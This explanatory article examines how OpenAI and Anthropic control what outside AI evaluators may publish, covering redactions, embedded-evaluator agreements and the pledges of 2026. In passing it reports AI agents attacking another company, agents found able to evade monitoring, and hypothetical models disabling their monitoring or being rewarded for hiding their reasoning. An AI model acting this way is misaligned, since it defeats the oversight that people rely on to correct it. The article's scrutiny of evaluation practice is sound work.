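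The report marks many of the individual gaps. The investigators' private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, citing intellectual property, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others in curly brackets. OpenAI also removed some context about how it had trained and used the main model involved. Losing this context matters more than losing the quotations, because readers would want it when judging whether OpenAI's other models might behave the same way.

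METR and Redwood accepted stricter terms that summer for a separate review of how OpenAI monitors its agents. Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* says that OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public got a broad summary in October, ten weeks after the review ended. The evaluators had found ways for agents to avoid monitoring, so withholding the details was sensible at least until OpenAI had fixed the weaknesses. But the evaluators also could not independently disclose OpenAI's redactions, even though they could have said that the summary left something out without revealing the vulnerabilities.

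| Arrangement | Purpose of OpenAI's review | OpenAI's power over publication | What readers can learn about redactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's GPT-5 report | Confidentiality and accuracy | Approval required | METR said they did not affect its conclusions, and Sato listed them |
| OpenAI's contract excerpts | Confidentiality and accuracy | Written approval required | No promise to tell readers |
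| Hugging Face investigation | Removing non-public information | Could redact nearly anything | A general statement, with many gaps marked |
| Review of OpenAI's monitoring | Removing sensitive information | Only a broad summary published, which OpenAI could redact | Evaluators could not disclose them independently |

### Compared with the university rule

Sponsors of university research can usually have their own confidential data removed from a paper, but not the findings. In OpenAI's contract excerpts, even an evaluator's own results count as confidential if they come from an unreleased model.

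Suppose an evaluator finds that an unreleased model disabled its monitoring in 12 of 400 trials. Under an ordinary university clause, OpenAI could remove its confidential description of how the monitoring works, but not the result. The contract excerpt that requires approval would let it withhold both.

AI companies have reasons to want wider limits than a university sponsor gets. An evaluator may see a product months before competitors know about it, and a report could reveal the company's plans. This is a good reason to delay publication until the launch, but that rule works badly for a model the company never intends to release, such as the main model in the Hugging Face attack. In that case, it would have kept the public from learning about an attack on another company.

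Evaluators may also discover working attacks or use dangerous test questions. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* says that evaluators should be as transparent as possible by default. As AISI summarises its position, though, they should withhold details of jailbreaks and hazardous datasets. Publishing these could help attackers, and it could contaminate later tests because a model trained on the questions may get a score that overstates its abilities.

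Trade secrets are the hardest to deal with because they can stay valuable long after a launch. Evaluators often work with several AI companies, which worry that evaluators' embedded staff will take information to rivals. But a person familiar with evaluators' past dealings with the companies told Reuters that information the companies consider crucial intellectual property can also matter for judging a model's risks. The training context missing from the Hugging Face report is a likely example. A company could let a second outside expert read an omitted passage and say publicly whether leaving it out changes the report's conclusion.

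METR (2025) reviewed a risk report that Anthropic had written about its own models, and judged that the redactions were justified on balance and that Anthropic had marked them accurately. This helps readers who can't see the missing text. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR tried to indicate where its conclusions depend on non-public evidence, but it did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out of its report.

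### Does dependence on access soften reports?

An evaluator that needs a company's permission to do its work has reason to avoid upsetting that company. Wijk and colleagues acknowledged this in a footnote to the Hugging Face report. They knew their investigation might discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and wrote that such considerations "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction. They also changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback.

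The evaluators stood by their conclusions, and a report describing hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacking another company is unflattering to OpenAI. The footnote is still good evidence that dependence can affect how an evaluator writes, even if it doesn't change the findings. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* blamed OpenAI for its restrictive terms and wanted investigators to have the same access and editorial independence as the US National Transportation Safety Board.

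Refusing payment reduces METR's dependence on AI companies but doesn't eliminate it. The Hugging Face team used about $400,000 worth of free credits from OpenAI in six days. METR also tests some released models, including DeepSeek-R1, without the developer's involvement, so the developer has no contractual right to delay those reports. But an evaluator can't test an unreleased model or inspect a company's internal records without the company's cooperation.

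### The pledges of September 2026

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to giving independent evaluators employee-level access. Researchers call this embedded evaluation because the evaluators work inside the company. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, also promised to adopt the approach.

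Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the negotiations who said that, on 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were both still seeking strict control over publications. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports, only following its standard practice of redacting confidential information. That would improve on its 2025 contracts, though a broad definition of "confidential" could give it much of the same power.

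METR proposed its own conditions on 14 October. It wanted companies to allow private staff interviews and timely publication, and to be open about redactions and limits on access. Anthropic announced its terms for METR the next day. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* says Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or the company's practices. It can require narrow redactions, and METR can publicly object to them without revealing what they cover. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* adds that the categories for redaction are fixed in advance.

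These terms are close to the university rule but better in one respect, because METR can tell readers when it thinks Anthropic has removed too much. Anthropic still withholds customer data, legally privileged information and, usually, its models' architecture.

Anthropic doesn't offer the same freedom to every evaluator. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the company's August risk report, needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic says it wants this control while new evaluators learn how its models work and build a relationship with the company. That may be a reasonable precaution against mistakes, but it means Amodei's promise doesn't yet cover new evaluators. It also gives SecureBio a reason to be agreeable, because Anthropic will decide after the review whether to expand SecureBio's rights. In September Anthropic said it was still working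 out how Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture, would report its findings.

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo, which tests whether models might secretly work against their developers, has given the clearest account of its publication terms. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes that account. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but may not request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them.

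Under a further restriction, Apollo can publish what it learns from OpenAI's staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer told Apollo that a training run had rewarded a model for hiding its reasoning, and OpenAI declined to confirm this, Apollo would need other evidence before it could publish the claim. It could still say that OpenAI had declined and explain how that limited its conclusions. The restriction protects OpenAI against office rumours, but it also makes it easier for OpenAI to keep a true but embarrassing account out of the report.

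Other researchers complained that access fell short of what Altman had promised. *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (Boise State Public Radio, 2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who objected that none of the evaluators could read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seemed able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that the industry has no standards for embedded evaluations yet and that the company expects to deepen these relationships over time. Without access to the most important evidence, evaluators benefit less from the right to publish freely.

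Less is public about the terms for the other three. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Goodfire will publish what it discovers, although its work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have published its full agreements with embedded evaluators. The public accounts also don't include how many days either company has to review a draft, so a company that can't veto a report may still be able to delay it until the model it describes is out of date.

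Both companies made these promises voluntarily and could offer the next evaluator worse terms. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes including embedded evaluators in legislation on advanced AI. Such a law could set a review period and list the permitted grounds for redaction, so evaluators would not have to negotiate these terms with the company they were about to examine.
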